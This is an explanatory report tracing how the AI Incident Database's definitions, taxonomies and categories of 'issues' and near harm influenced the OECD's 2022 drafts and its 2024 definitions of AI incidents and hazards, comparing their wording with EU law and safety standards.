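# How the AI Incident Database influenced the OECD's definitions of AI incidents and its reporting framework

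## The AI Incident Database and its definition of an incident before the OECD drafts

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public catalogue of events in which an AI system allegedly caused or nearly caused harm. It opened in November 2020, and the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative now runs it. Its entries range from crashes of self-driving cars to the arrest of a person after a translation system rendered their social media post "good morning" as "attack them".

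In 2022 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body with 38 member states, was working on its own definition of an AI incident, with input from the people behind the AI Incident Database (AIID). Judging how much the OECD took from them requires knowing what they already meant by "incident" and when they began using it that way. The dates are harder to establish than the meaning because the definition appeared largely in web guidance that the editors kept revising.

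### Origins

Sean McGregor, a machine learning researcher, started the AI Incident Database. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026), a talk at a workshop of the US standards agency NIST, McGregor said it began as "a humble spreadsheet" in 2018. McGregor published the case for the database in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020). The paper argues that mature industries such as aviation collect records of their failures and use them to improve safety, while AI companies repeat each other's mistakes because developers have no such shared record.

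The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of technology companies, universities and civil society groups, sponsored the early work on the database. Its staff have since written that the project began because the coalition's own research community needed an overview of AI safety and fairness failures and had found none. McGregor's launch announcement for the Partnership on AI, *When AI Systems Fail*, listed product managers, risk officers, engineers and researchers as users, but not regulators or legislators. For example, a product manager planning a recommender system for children could look up incident 1, in which YouTube Kids recommended inappropriate content, and write requirements to prevent a repeat.

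The collection was small at first. The Batch's *Cataloging AI Gone Wrong*, an early newsletter item, reports McGregor's count of 1,174 articles on 77 incidents. It also describes a notion of AI broad enough to include deterministic software, such as the flight control system involved in the Boeing 737 Max crashes.

The Responsible AI Collaborative came after the database. It was still advertising for its founding staff in March 2022, and Schwartz (2022) reported in *RAIC Holds First All-Hands Meeting* that it had reached full staffing on 12 July. The organisation was therefore very new when the OECD held its first workshops on a definition that summer.

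### From report to incident

A record in the AIID consists of an incident and its reports. A report is a source document, usually a news article, with its own author, date and text. An incident is the editors' short, numbered account of one event, and it may have many reports attached. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), the second version of the public Editor's Guide, summarizes the rule as "A report is evidence" and gives the example of a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance. A local newspaper covers the obstruction, and a regulator later opens an investigation into it. Because nothing new has happened to anyone, the regulator's notice is added as another report under the same incident number.

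Anyone can submit a report through a web form. An editor then checks whether the database already has the event, decides whether it qualifies, and writes a cautious title and a description of about 500 characters. The editor also names the alleged developer, the alleged deployer (whoever used the system in the real world) and the parties harmed or nearly harmed. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) counted 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in a full copy of the database downloaded in March 2025, with between one and 58 reports per incident.

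The AI Incident Database's *About* page lists only two current incident editors, Daniel Atherton and McGregor, and the leaderboard credits Atherton with 902 new incidents, against 156 for all anonymous contributors together. In practice, the definition has been whatever a handful of editors could apply consistently to press coverage. That coverage is also skewed. In *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents* (2021), McGregor warned that submitters came mostly from the English-speaking world and that staff at the Partnership's member organisations had supplied much of the original data, one reason Google, Facebook and Microsoft ranked so high among the companies reported.

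### The aviation model and the word "incident"

McGregor modeled the AIID on two existing systems. One was the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list in computer security, which gives every publicly known software flaw a fixed identifier that anyone can cite. The AIID numbers its incidents for the same purpose. The other was aviation, where investigators publish detailed findings on crashes and close calls. According to the AI Incident Database's *Defining an "AI Incident"*, air fatalities per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, partly because of this practice.

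Aviation distinguishes accidents, which involve substantial damage or loss of life, from incidents, which substantially raise the risk of an accident. A small cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an incident, but if it burns crew members before they put it out, it is an accident. The AIID uses "incident" for both categories, so the term covers a pedestrian's death as well as a narrowly avoided collision.

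In a 2026 talk, McGregor explained the choice of "incident" by ruling out other terms. "Accidents", "failures" and "malfunctions" exclude intentional harm. "Vulnerabilities", "threats" and "hazards" do not name events. "Crashes", "recalls" and "misuse" are too specific. McGregor was recalling the choice some eight years later, but the explanation fits the database's contents, which have long included deliberate misuse such as deepfake scams.

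The analogy with aviation breaks down because the AIID's editors work from press reports, whereas air crash investigators can examine the wreckage and flight data. Richards and colleagues cite several critics who argue that press reports rarely contain enough technical detail for a developer to avoid the same mistake, and they accept that the database falls short of its original aim in this respect. The editors invited developers and deployers to respond publicly to incidents, but only 5.8% of new incidents since that effort began have a response. This lack of evidence may explain much of the caution in the definition.

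### The wording and its dates

The AIID's earliest definition of an incident is the least certain. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) attributes to McGregor's founding paper the idea that an incident is a situation in which AI systems "caused, or very nearly caused, real-world harm". That phrase does not appear in the founding paper, which describes incidents as "intelligent system failures experienced in the real world". The 2026 paper's wording may come from early guidance on the AIID website, or it may be a fair paraphrase of early practice. The idea was in use by June 2021, when the trade press article *When AI goes wrong* (Wright, 2021) described the AIID as a collection of incidents causing harm or "near harm".

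Zachary Arnold, who worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, was among those who gave McGregor informal lists of incidents before the launch. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) credits Arnold with contributing to "the first incident criteria and definition", without specifying which words were Arnold's. A policy analyst therefore helped draft the AIID's definition well before any recorded contact with the OECD.

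The same paper, from November 2022, contains the first securely dated version of the modern wording: "An alleged harm or near harm event where an AI system is implicated." McGregor and colleagues repeated it word for word in a blog post the following month. Both times they called it the *short* definition, which suggests that a longer one existed or was in preparation.

*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, September 2024) quotes a longer definition from the editors' guidelines. This definition keeps the short formula and adds that the harm must affect "people, property, or the environment". The paper is the earliest dated text to contain those words. Richards and colleagues (2025) and *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) quote the same definition, and it is unchanged in the October 2026 guide.

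The added words could have entered the guidelines at any time up to September 2024, perhaps before the short version appeared. The OECD's own definition, published in May 2024, lists harm to "property, communities or the environment", and the EU's AI Act of the same year covers serious harm to "property or the environment". Of the three phrases, the AIID's is the last to appear in a dated source. It could be older than that source, but the resemblance alone cannot show that the OECD borrowed from the AIID.

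### What the definition means

The definition includes the word "alleged" because the editors depend on what others have published. Atherton and McGregor write that the database "does not independently adjudicate every factual claim", and they ask editors to use words like "reportedly" in titles unless a company has admitted the event or a court or regulator has made a finding. McGregor and colleagues were already working this way in 2022, when they wrote that most decisions depend on whether someone is alleging that an event meets the criteria. The editors also define harm loosely. Richards and colleagues report that contributors should document a harm if they can make a "plausible argument" that it occurred. The threshold is deliberately low, and it would be hard to use in a law that penalises companies for failing to report.

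An event counts as "near harm" only if the system helped set off a chain of events that could readily have ended in harm, and something outside the system stopped it. In the guide's example, a robot behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power. If the robot instead detects its own abnormal movement and shuts itself down, the event is usually not near harm, because a built-in safeguard worked. A bank employee who stops a customer from sending money to a scammer using a cloned voice also counts as an outside factor. Paeth and colleagues give a real case, incident 8, in which Uber's self-driving cars ran red lights.

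The AIID's definition of an incident excludes harm that might happen in the future. A researcher who shows that a few marks on a stop sign can fool an image classifier has found a vulnerability, but no car has yet run a stop sign because of it. Since 2022 the AIID has filed such reports separately, as "issues".

"Implicated" sets the causal standard. The AI system must have played an important part in the chain of events, though it need not have been the only or largest part. The guide offers a practical "but-for" test, which is whether the harm would probably have occurred in substantially the same way without the system. If a company gathers employee data for an AI project and exposes it through badly set access controls, the event fails the test because the leak needed no AI. A fake video of a candidate passes, even if the software that generated it worked as its makers intended. Fraud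 long predates voice cloning, so without the words "in substantially the same way", the test would exclude many AI-assisted scams from the database.

The guide postdates all the OECD papers, so its finer points are weak evidence of what the editors thought in 2022 unless an older text agrees. McGregor and colleagues' November 2022 paper agrees with the guide on the but-for test. It noted that facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints for Palestinians might not qualify as an incident, because the database required that an incident would not have happened without an AI system, and the human operators of a checkpoint might impose the same harms unaided.

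### The two main taxonomies

The definition determines which events enter the AIID, and the annotations determine what anyone can learn from them afterwards. The AIID organises these annotations in taxonomies, which are sets of fields and categories that outside groups or the editors apply to existing incidents. It hosts several taxonomies, on the view that "reasonable parties", as McGregor put it in 2021, will classify the same event differently.

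CSET's taxonomy focuses on harm. Arnold, McGregor, Helen Toner and others built the first edition, which went live in July 2021. Its fields, listed on the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page, include the type of harm, the economic sector, the system's level of autonomy, the probable intent, and severity on a five-step scale from "negligible" to "critical". Annotators rate a near miss by the harm that almost happened, so an event that almost killed many people is rated "critical", just as it would be if they had died. Another field records whether an incident caused harm or was a near miss. Annotators answered "harm caused" for 41 incidents, "near miss" for 15 and "unclear" for 44, which suggests that the distinction was hard to apply to news stories.

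A second edition followed, with a stricter definition of harm. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* page, it requires an entity that experienced a harm event or harm issue, and a direct link between that harm and the behaviour of an AI system. Two annotators classify each incident independently. Many incidents that the AIID's editors accepted do not meet the CSET definition. Of 82 annotated incidents in the information and communication sector, 59 met it.

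The Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy (GMF), by Nikiforos Pittaras and McGregor, focuses on causes. Annotators record what a system was for, what technology it used and what technical fault probably led to the failure. For example, they might record face recognition as the goal, a neural network as the technology and biased training data as the fault. Outsiders seldom know the real cause, so annotators also mark each label as "known" or "potential". In 2024, Paeth and colleagues counted more than 750 incidents in the database, of which only 214 had annotations under the second edition of CSET's taxonomy and 188 under GMF.

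### The OECD and its papers

The OECD works mainly through research, statistics and negotiated standards. National delegates sit on its committees and working parties, and a permanent secretariat in Paris drafts most of the text. Its member states can adopt Decisions, which bind them, and Recommendations, which carry political weight without legal force. The papers on AI incidents that it published between 2023 and 2025 are policy papers, not Decisions or Recommendations, and they don't require governments to use their definitions or companies to report anything. The AI Act, by contrast, is law, and Sidhu and colleagues list its deadlines for notifying serious incidents: two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and fifteen otherwise. An OECD definition gains legal force only if a legislature or regulator adopts it.

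## The 2022 drafts: OECD workshops and new categories at the database

An OECD expert group on AI classification and risk began working on AI incidents in 2020, the year the AIID opened to the public. The fullest account of that work is in the annexes to *Stocktaking for the Development of an AI Incident Definition* (Perset, Aranda and colleagues, 2023), a survey of how standards and laws define incidents. According to the annexes, the OECD sought feedback from parties already tracking or researching AI incidents. They list the Responsible AI Collaborative, the organization behind the AIID, first, followed by three public bodies: the European Commission, NIST and Singapore's media and technology regulator. It is hard to tell how much of the Collaborative's advice the OECD took, because the annexes don't attribute opinions to anyone by name.

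### From Singapore to the concept note

The earliest consultation the OECD lists took place on 29 March 2022, when Singapore held an "AI Industry Dialogue on the OECD Global AI Incident Tracker". The attendance list has 22 entries, mostly companies, including Google, Microsoft, the ride-hailing firm Grab, several banks and the operator of Changi Airport. It does not include the AIID. Judging by the event's title, the OECD planned to collect incidents itself before it had settled on a definition of an incident.

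On 25 May the OECD took the subject to its Working Party on AI Governance (AIGO), where national delegations discuss drafts. Many questions were still open, including who should report an incident, to whom, what would encourage them to report, and whether they should be required to by law. In the discussions that followed, the definition of an incident came first.

The expert group saw a "strawman" definition, meaning a rough draft offered for criticism, on 6 July. Informal workshops followed on 19 July and 11 August, and on 22 September the group gave further feedback jointly with the OECD's experts on tools and accountability. Nine organisations took part in the two workshops:

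- the OECD itself
- the European Commission
- the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, listed as one
- CEPS, a think tank
- NIST
- CSET
- the AIID
- XPrize, which runs technology competitions
- the Jožef Stefan Institute, a research institute

Two of the nine seats at this gathering went to organisations involved in the database, counting CSET, which had built the harm taxonomy that the AIID hosted. Perset and colleagues do not reproduce the July draft, so it cannot be compared with the AIID's definition at the time.

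In November 2022 the OECD secretariat presented AIGO with a concept note that proposed a common reporting framework and contained a working definition. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) names the note as one of the bases of the definition that the OECD later published.

### Two preliminary wordings

The concept note defined an AI incident as "an event where the development or use of an AI system" either "caused harm to person(s), property, or the environment" or "infringed upon human rights, including privacy and non-discrimination".

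Annex B of the stocktaking paper has a slightly different version. It inserts "[allegedly]" before the harms and replaces the "or" with "including by", so that infringing someone's rights becomes a way of harming them rather than an alternative to harm. Perset and colleagues call this the current working proposal but give no date, so it could come from the 2022 workshops or from a revision in 2023.

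Square brackets in a negotiated draft usually mark words that the parties have not agreed on. If the parties did disagree about "[allegedly]", the reason may have been that a regulator deciding whether a company has broken a reporting rule would want firmer wording than the AIID's editors, who need "alleged" because they cannot establish the facts themselves. "[Allegedly]" is the closest match to the AIID's wording in the OECD drafts, and it was dropped before the 2024 definition. Still, the OECD had its own reason to consider the word, since it was planning a monitor that would also depend on news articles.

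The concept note also shares a phrase with the AIID's longer definition, but here the OECD's wording has the earlier date. The note's "person(s), property, or the environment" is almost identical to the AIID's "people, property, or the environment", which first appears in a dated text in September 2024, nearly two years later. Neither side needed to copy the other, because similar wording was already in use. Perset and colleagues quote ISO/IEC Guide 51, a 2014 guide for writers of safety standards, which has "people, property or the environment", and the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, which has "property or the environment". Both the Commission and the European standards bodies attended the workshops.

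Annex B proposes two further categories that fall short of an incident. A "near miss" is an event in which an AI system almost caused harm but luck, rather than a safety measure, prevented it. An "AI incident hazard" is a situation involving a risk from an AI system, "or the perception thereof", of harm that has not yet occurred. An incident involving bodily injury or death could count as a "serious incident", as in the Commission's proposal.

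Perset and colleagues illustrate the scheme with self-driving cars. A model that is on sale with known defects is a hazard. If one of these cars fails to stop at an intersection, the event is a near miss if nobody is harmed and an incident if somebody is. The AIID would file both as incidents, whereas the OECD draft gives near misses their own category. Both schemes exclude cases where a built-in safeguard worked, so they cover much the same near misses.

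### What the workshop participants argued

Perset and colleagues summarise the workshops by topic and credit each point only to "participants", "several participants" or "others", so none of the arguments can safely be attributed to the AIID, though some fit its practice well.

Participants agreed that a definition should be able to capture events where a system nearly caused harm, because people can learn from them. They thought this would require several tiers, with near misses in a broader class of "candidate" incidents. They had not settled on names. Experts had proposed "candidates", "issues", "hazards" and "potential incidents", and any choice had to be consistent with the vocabulary of existing risk management standards. Perset and colleagues add that several partners had developed or were developing their own tiers. They do not name these partners, but the AIID was developing its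 own tiers at the time and used the term "issues".

Participants also worried about proving cause, since the chain of events behind an AI incident can be hard to establish. They wanted guidelines that would distinguish causing an incident from nearly causing it or contributing to it. The concept note's term, "caused", did little to help with this, while the AIID's term, "implicated", requires less proof.

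Participants doubted that a broad consensus on a short definition of harm was practical. They suggested defining a process instead, in which the people affected and those responsible would assess each case. They also thought severity should probably determine what must be reported, whether or not it was part of the core definition.

Participants disagreed more clearly about human rights. They wanted "harm" to include infringements of privacy and non-discrimination as well as injuries and financial losses, and a reference to rights could also cover harms to whole groups. Evidence of such harms is difficult to produce, so several participants suggested concentrating on infringements with legal precedent. Others cautioned against using rights violations to identify incidents at all, because tangible harm may be hard to demonstrate. Both OECD wordings kept human rights, and neither limits them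 to rights with legal precedent.

Participants leaned towards voluntary reporting. They argued that compulsory reporting could discourage companies from coming forward, so that near misses in particular would go unreported, and that a voluntary scheme needs strong trust because companies risk their reputations by reporting. However, they also expected most reports to come from people harmed by AI and not from industry, so they recommended channels for whistleblowers. This weakens the case for relying on companies' goodwill. A person harmed by a system can report an incident, but often only the company will know about a near miss, and it risks its reputation by reporting one.

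Two smaller points also resembled the AIID's approach. The first was that "smart contracts", programs that carry out cryptocurrency trades automatically, may use no recognised AI technique yet can cause similar harms, so a narrow definition of AI would miss them. The early AIID was similarly flexible about what counted as AI. Second, participants asked the OECD to pilot its definition alongside the planned monitor and then revise it, so that an understanding of incidents would develop "from the bottom up". The AIID's editors had been developing their understanding this way, case by case, since 2020.

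### Issues, variants and shared identifiers

During these discussions, the AIID was revising its own categories. By November 2022 it held more than 300 incidents and more than 2,000 reports. It also had a backlog of submissions that did not meet its criteria for an incident but seemed too useful to discard. McGregor and colleagues proposed a solution in a paper for a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference.

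Their main change was to add a second tier, the "issue", for a harm that someone expects or suspects from an AI system but that "has yet to occur or be detected". One example in McGregor and colleagues' blog post about the paper is a news story that China had developed an AI "prosecutor" that could press charges. This was not an incident because nobody had yet been wrongly charged. Another example is a general warning about deepfakes in online relationships, which had no specific victim. The editors could also use the new tier for disputed cases that they had not been comfortable accepting or rejecting, such as facial recognition at checkpoints.

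The model came from computer security, which distinguishes a known weakness in server software from the actual exposure of private data. Operators should fix the weakness before anyone exploits it. American aviation rules require operators to report accidents but leave the reporting of lesser incidents mostly voluntary, and McGregor and colleagues expected AI regulators to draw a similar line, each in a slightly different place. If a country penalised companies for hiding incidents, a lower tier would let a company disclose an event first and argue about its classification afterwards. Unlike the OECD summary's answer to companies' reluctance to report, this one can also work when reporting is compulsory.

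A "variant" has the same causes as a known incident, involves the same system, and produces similar harms. Editors can attach it to that incident with little work, which helps because a chatbot or image generator can produce thousands of similar harms, too many to write up individually. The editors also hoped to gather the inputs that had produced harm into large datasets that developers could use for safety tests.

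To number variants, McGregor and colleagues proposed a new identifier made up of a numbering authority, an incident number and a variant number, so that "AIID:8.2" would refer to variant 2 of the AIID's incident 8. The AIID was the only authority at the time, but they expected others, perhaps with country codes, and the identifiers would let several national databases refer to the same event without confusion. They were also adapting the database's software to share data among countries, regulators and companies. They planned for many linked databases while the OECD was designing a single global monitor.

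### Evidence that the OECD influenced the database

The database and the OECD influenced each other's work in 2022, as the people involved said at the time. The acknowledgements of the NeurIPS paper describe its definitions and discussions as "greatly influenced by ongoing efforts" at the OECD to adopt a shared definition. This is strong evidence, because McGregor and colleagues had every reason to present the categories as their own. The blog post of 9 December 2022 repeats the acknowledgement and adds that the Collaborative "is providing input" to the OECD expert group on a two-tier framework "similar to that being explored here".

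The wording supports them. Both the AIID's issue and the OECD's hazard concern harm that "has yet to occur". The AIID adds "or be detected", and the OECD workshop notes similarly count as a hazard a system that people reasonably suspect of having already caused unidentified incidents. Two groups working separately would be unlikely to arrive at both parts of this idea. It is unclear which group had it first. The NeurIPS paper cites web pages that McGregor and colleagues consulted on 22 and 25 September 2022, so they were probably still writing it after both OECD workshops. But their backlog of unclassifiable reports was older than the paper, and they may have taken the problem to the workshops and found a better name for it there.

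The OECD's vocabulary continued to affect the AIID after 2022. In 2024 Paeth and colleagues predicted that "hazard" was "likely to be the dominant term moving forward" and promised to harmonise the AIID's issues with the OECD's hazards. They gave the OECD's term as "AI incident hazard", the phrase from the drafts, although the OECD had shortened it to "AI hazard" in the definition it published that May. The AIID has only partly done so. In the October 2026 guide, Atherton and McGregor explain an issue as "a hazard, vulnerability, recurring concern, or potential harm", but the category is still called an issue.

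### The people in between

Three people link the AIID to the OECD's papers: McGregor, Kevin Paeth and Heather Frase. Their affiliations changed, which makes the papers' credits harder to interpret.

McGregor represented the Responsible AI Collaborative throughout and also helped start the Digital Safety Research Institute, part of the non-profit UL Research Institutes. The OECD's profile *Sean McGregor* lists him as a member of its expert groups on AI incidents and on AI risk and accountability. Frase was a senior fellow at CSET, where she worked on the second edition of its harm taxonomy for the AIID, and then founded the company verAItech. Her INFORMS speaker biography, *Heather Frase*, also lists her as a board member of the Responsible AI Collaborative.

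Paeth's career path is the most important and the least clear. A former Google engineer, Paeth co-wrote the AIID's 2022 paper while at MIT. According to the OECD's profile *Kevin Paeth*, Paeth later led development of the AIID at the Digital Safety Research Institute. The profile leaves out a job as a policy consultant in the OECD's own AI unit, which Paeth mentions on a personal website without giving dates.

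*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) is the third OECD paper to credit them. The table shows how the credits changed, with affiliations as printed.

| | Perset and colleagues, 2023 | Perset and Aranda, 2024 | Perset and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGregor | Feedback and suggestions (Responsible AI Collaborative) | Feedback and suggestions (Responsible AI Collaborative) | One of 44 named contributors (Responsible AI Collaborative) |
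| Paeth | Contributions to development and drafting (no affiliation) | "Initial research, stocktaking and drafting", plus feedback (UL Research Institutes) | One of 44 named contributors (UL Research Institutes) |
| Frase | Feedback and suggestions (CSET) | Feedback and suggestions (CSET) | One of 44 named contributors (verAItech) |

All three papers list OECD staff as authors, and none of the three go-betweens chaired the expert group. Its co-chairs came from the European Commission, NIST, the White House science office (one later moved to the US AI Safety Institute) and the Jožef Stefan Institute. Paeth is the only go-between with a drafting credit, which no longer appears in 2025.

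UL Research Institutes' *Digital Safety Research Institute Helps Define AI Safety Terminology* states that Paeth and McGregor both "served as experts in its drafting", referring to the OECD's 2024 paper on definitions, and that they contributed insights from developing the AIID. The OECD's acknowledgements support the drafting claim for Paeth but credit McGregor only with feedback and other contributions. UL Research Institutes also calls the paper a "recommendation", but it is a policy paper without that formal status.

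Even Paeth's credit does not show that the AIID drafted part of the OECD's text, because the affiliation printed in 2024 may be where Paeth worked by then. The 2023 paper names Paeth without an affiliation in its sentence about the OECD's own drafting team, which suggests that at least some of the work dates from the consultancy. If so, the OECD was paying Paeth for the drafting, and Paeth was also helping to write the AIID's new definitions in the autumn of 2022.

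## From the 2023 stocktaking to the 2024 definitions

In January 2023 the OECD set up an expert group on AI incidents, which took over from the group on classification and risk. The new group discussed drafts of the stocktaking paper at three meetings that spring and summer. The OECD published that paper in October 2023 and a second paper, containing the definitions, in May 2024. Of the two, only the stocktaking paper cites the AIID.

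### What the survey found

The OECD later counted more than 30 frameworks, standards and legal instruments in the stocktaking. Perset and colleagues collected definitions of risk, harm, hazard, incident, accident and serious incident from fields such as road vehicles, aviation, nuclear power, medical devices and cybersecurity. Nearly every definition of an incident was based on harm, but some meant harm that had happened, some meant harm that might happen, and some included both.

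The word "incident" had no settled meaning. In American and European aviation rules, an incident is an occurrence, other than an accident, that "affects or could affect the safety of operations". On the international nuclear event scale, only the lowest three of the seven levels are called incidents. Under a NIST cybersecurity framework, an event is an incident only if it has an actual impact on an organisation. Perset and colleagues concluded that in technical standards, incidents "may or may not result in harm".

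Perset and Aranda later cited this survey when they wrote that actual harm is "often associated with the concept of an incident". The survey only partly supports this. The OECD chose one of several usages when it restricted the term to actual harm. The AIID's usage, which includes near harm, is closer to the business continuity standard in the survey, where an incident "can be, or could lead to" a disruption.

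In the survey, Perset and colleagues also explained that the OECD preferred "incident" because "accident" could mislead where someone intends the harm, as with malicious deepfakes. McGregor has given the same reason for the AIID's choice of word, but the OECD needn't have learned it from the AIID, because cybersecurity specialists already used "incident" for deliberate attacks. Perset and colleagues did observe that academic and civil society efforts to document AI harms had begun using the term. They probably had the AIID in mind, although they did not name it there.

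### Which CSET taxonomy the OECD used

The clearest AIID material in the survey is a boxed example headed "The CSET Taxonomy". Perset and colleagues wrote that no widely accepted system yet covered all the dimensions of AI harm and called this taxonomy a step towards one. They took it from the AIID's website, which they consulted in March 2023. The box sets out five levels of severity:

- **Negligible:** minor inconvenience or expense that is easy to remedy.
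- **Minor:** limited damage to property, social stability, the political system or civil liberties.
- **Moderate:** injuries but no deaths, or a material effect on financial, property, social or political interests or civil liberties.
- **Severe:** grave injury or death for a small number of people, or significant disruption of such interests at regional or national scale.
- **Critical:** many deaths, or serious disruption at national or global scale.

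All but the lowest level also cover harm that nearly happened.

This is the first edition of the taxonomy, which went live in 2021. The AI Incident Database's page for that edition has almost the same wording, and its other fields, including the types of harm, the social groups affected and the system's developer, match the rest of the box. The page's introduction calls the taxonomy "the second edition", but that text was apparently copied from the newer edition's page. CSET's *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, the 2023 framework behind the real second edition, left severity to "future versions".

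The OECD therefore reproduced a scale that CSET was moving away from, but did not adopt it. The 2024 paper has no five-step ranking from negligible to critical, and it leaves the assessment of "seriousness" to further discussion and to each jurisdiction. The box shows that the OECD's drafters read the AIID's site and found its material useful as an example, but the final definitions are not based on it.

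### Why near misses became hazards

The expert group's early classification had four levels: hazard, near miss, incident and severe incident. By October 2023 the group had dropped the near-miss category. Perset and colleagues report that experts agreed to count near misses as hazards because it was difficult to determine objectively when a hazard had nearly caused an incident.

The AIID's own data supports this concern. Annotators using the first CSET taxonomy marked far more incidents "unclear" than "near miss". The AIID's editors try to get around the problem by also asking whether something outside the system stopped the harm. This test is easier to apply than a measure of closeness, but the editors need to know why no harm occurred, and news stories may not include that information.

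After the merger, a hazard can be either a close call on a public road or a flaw someone has noticed in training data, so a count of hazards mixes the two. Sidhu and colleagues point out that mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically and that no widely adopted equivalent exists for AI. They also note that a 2025 proposal for mandatory reporting, co-written by Frase, builds on the OECD's definition but uses "AI incident" for both incidents and near misses. So at least one person who had advised the OECD found the broader meaning more useful for reporting.

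### The 2024 definitions

Under the OECD's definition, an AI incident is "an event, circumstance or series of events" that meets two conditions. It must involve the development, use or malfunction of at least one AI system, and this must lead, directly or indirectly, to at least one of four kinds of harm:

- (a) injury to people or harm to their health
- (b) disruption of the running of critical infrastructure
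- (c) violations of human rights, or breaches of laws on fundamental rights, labour rights or intellectual property
- (d) harm to property, communities or the environment

The definition of an AI hazard has the same structure, except that the system "could plausibly lead to an AI incident". Perset and Aranda state that this definition includes near misses.

A serious AI incident involves a death or a serious form of one of the four harms, and for infrastructure the disruption must also be irreversible. An AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. That wording comes from the United Nations and the Red Cross. A serious AI hazard is one that could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster.

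The four categories are broader than their names suggest. Perset and Aranda place psychological harm under health, and disinformation, hate speech and damage to a person's reputation under rights. Financial losses and damage to an organisation's reputation count as harm to property. Election interference may fall under infrastructure in one country and harm to communities in another. Misuse counts, whether intentional or not. A system can also cause an incident before deployment, for example if its developer infringes copyright by training it on proprietary material.

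A few months later, Paeth and colleagues, including McGregor and Frase, wrote that they had contributed to intergovernmental work on the question. They added that such high-level definitions leave "many implementation details to the reader". An editor applying the OECD's definition still has to decide how much evidence of harm is enough and when a series of events counts as one incident.

### Where the wording came from

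Perset and Aranda name three sources for both main definitions: the 2022 concept note, the definition of a "serious incident" in the EU's draft AI Act, and discussions in AIGO and the expert group. Their 18 references are mostly laws, standards and publications by international bodies, and do not include the AIID or CSET. The 2023 stocktaking paper's list had included the Responsible AI Collaborative's founding report and two pages from the AIID's site. The 2024 paper's only documented link to the AIID is therefore indirect, through its citations of the stocktaking paper.

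The database could still have influenced the definitions despite the missing citation, because McGregor, Paeth and Frase took part in the discussions that were the third source, and the OECD does not attribute individual suggestions. But a comparison of the texts shows how much of the definitions could have come from the AI Act rather than from those discussions.

The 2024 definitions took more from the Act than from any other source. The annex to the 2024 paper reproduces the version that the European Parliament adopted on 13 March 2024, one day before the OECD committee approved the paper. Both texts use the phrase "directly or indirectly leads to any of the following", and both then list, in the same order, harm to health, disruption of "the management and operation of critical infrastructure", breaches of rights, and harm to property or the environment. The Act defines only serious incidents,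 but the OECD needed a general term, so it removed "serious" from most of the list and restored it for a separate category. It also replaced "Union law" with "applicable law", which suits an organisation with many members outside the EU, and added communities, human rights, and labour and intellectual property rights.

The concept note had already referred to "the development or use of an AI system" and to human rights. It did not use the word "malfunction", but the Act uses "malfunctioning", so the Act is the likely source of that word too.

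Some of this language is older than the AI Act. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly led, might have led or might lead to" death or other serious harm. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act uses nearly the same phrase, probably taken from that regulation. The 2024 version of the Act omits the words about what might happen. At the OECD, Perset and colleagues had suggested in 2023 that these words could describe a serious hazard.

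The table compares the AIID's definition with the OECD's. The last column is inferred from wording and dates, except where the OECD named the source.

| | AIID | OECD, 2024 | Likely origin of the OECD's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged or actual harm | An allegation is enough | Harm must result; "alleged" does not appear | AI Act, which also omits "alleged" |
| Near harm | An incident, if something outside the system prevented the harm | A hazard | Expert group's decision, reported in 2023 |
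| Potential harm | An "issue", if the harm has yet to occur or be detected | A hazard, if it could plausibly lead to an incident | "Hazard" from safety standards; the separate tier from discussions that included the AIID |
| Causal link | AI system is "implicated"; editors apply a but-for test | Development, use or malfunction "directly or indirectly leads to" harm | AI Act (named), and probably medical device law before it |
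| Human rights | Not in the definition; the editors' guide counts interference with civil liberties | A category of its own | Concept note and AI Act (both named) |
| List of harms | People, property, environment | Health, infrastructure, rights, and property, communities or the environment | AI Act (named), with older safety standards behind it |

The OECD and the AIID list similar harms, but both had older models to draw on. Besides ISO/IEC Guide 51, the OECD's survey quotes IEC 61508, a functional safety standard that listed "health, property or the environment" in 2010, a decade before the AIID opened.

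The AIID and OECD definitions word causation differently, but the results probably differ less. The AIID's "implicated" is deliberately easy to satisfy, and the OECD's "indirectly" also covers cases where the AI system is only one cause among several. The AIID adds a but-for test, which has no OECD equivalent. Paeth and colleagues concede that this test can be impossible to apply, because it depends on what would have happened without the system.

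The database could have informed the OECD's treatment of human rights. The first CSET taxonomy already listed harm to civil liberties, and in the second edition, according to the AI Incident Database's list of its fields, annotators record whether an incident violated "human rights, civil liberties, civil rights, or democratic norms". But the OECD's concept note had included human rights in the definition itself by November 2022, and the AIID's definition still doesn't mention them.

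The separate tier for potential harm is therefore the similarity to which the AIID most likely contributed, but even here the OECD moved away from the AIID's wording. The OECD's drafts had described a hazard as harm "that has yet to occur", almost the AIID's phrase for an issue, and had tried out "[allegedly]" in the definition of an incident. Neither appears in the 2024 definitions, whose wording is closer to EU law than that of the drafts.

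### Uber's red lights

In December 2016 a taxi's dashboard camera filmed one of Uber's self-driving cars going through a red light in San Francisco. Uber blamed the person monitoring the car and suspended them. But Fortune (2017), citing a *New York Times* report based on internal documents and two anonymous employees, wrote that the cars' mapping program had missed at least six red lights.

The AIID classifies this as an incident. Its entry, *Incident 8*, has nine reports attached and lists pedestrians and motorists as the parties "harmed". The label is misleading because the field also covers people who were nearly harmed. Paeth and colleagues use the case as their example of near harm. The cars would have hurt someone in other circumstances, and nothing in the system itself prevented harm.

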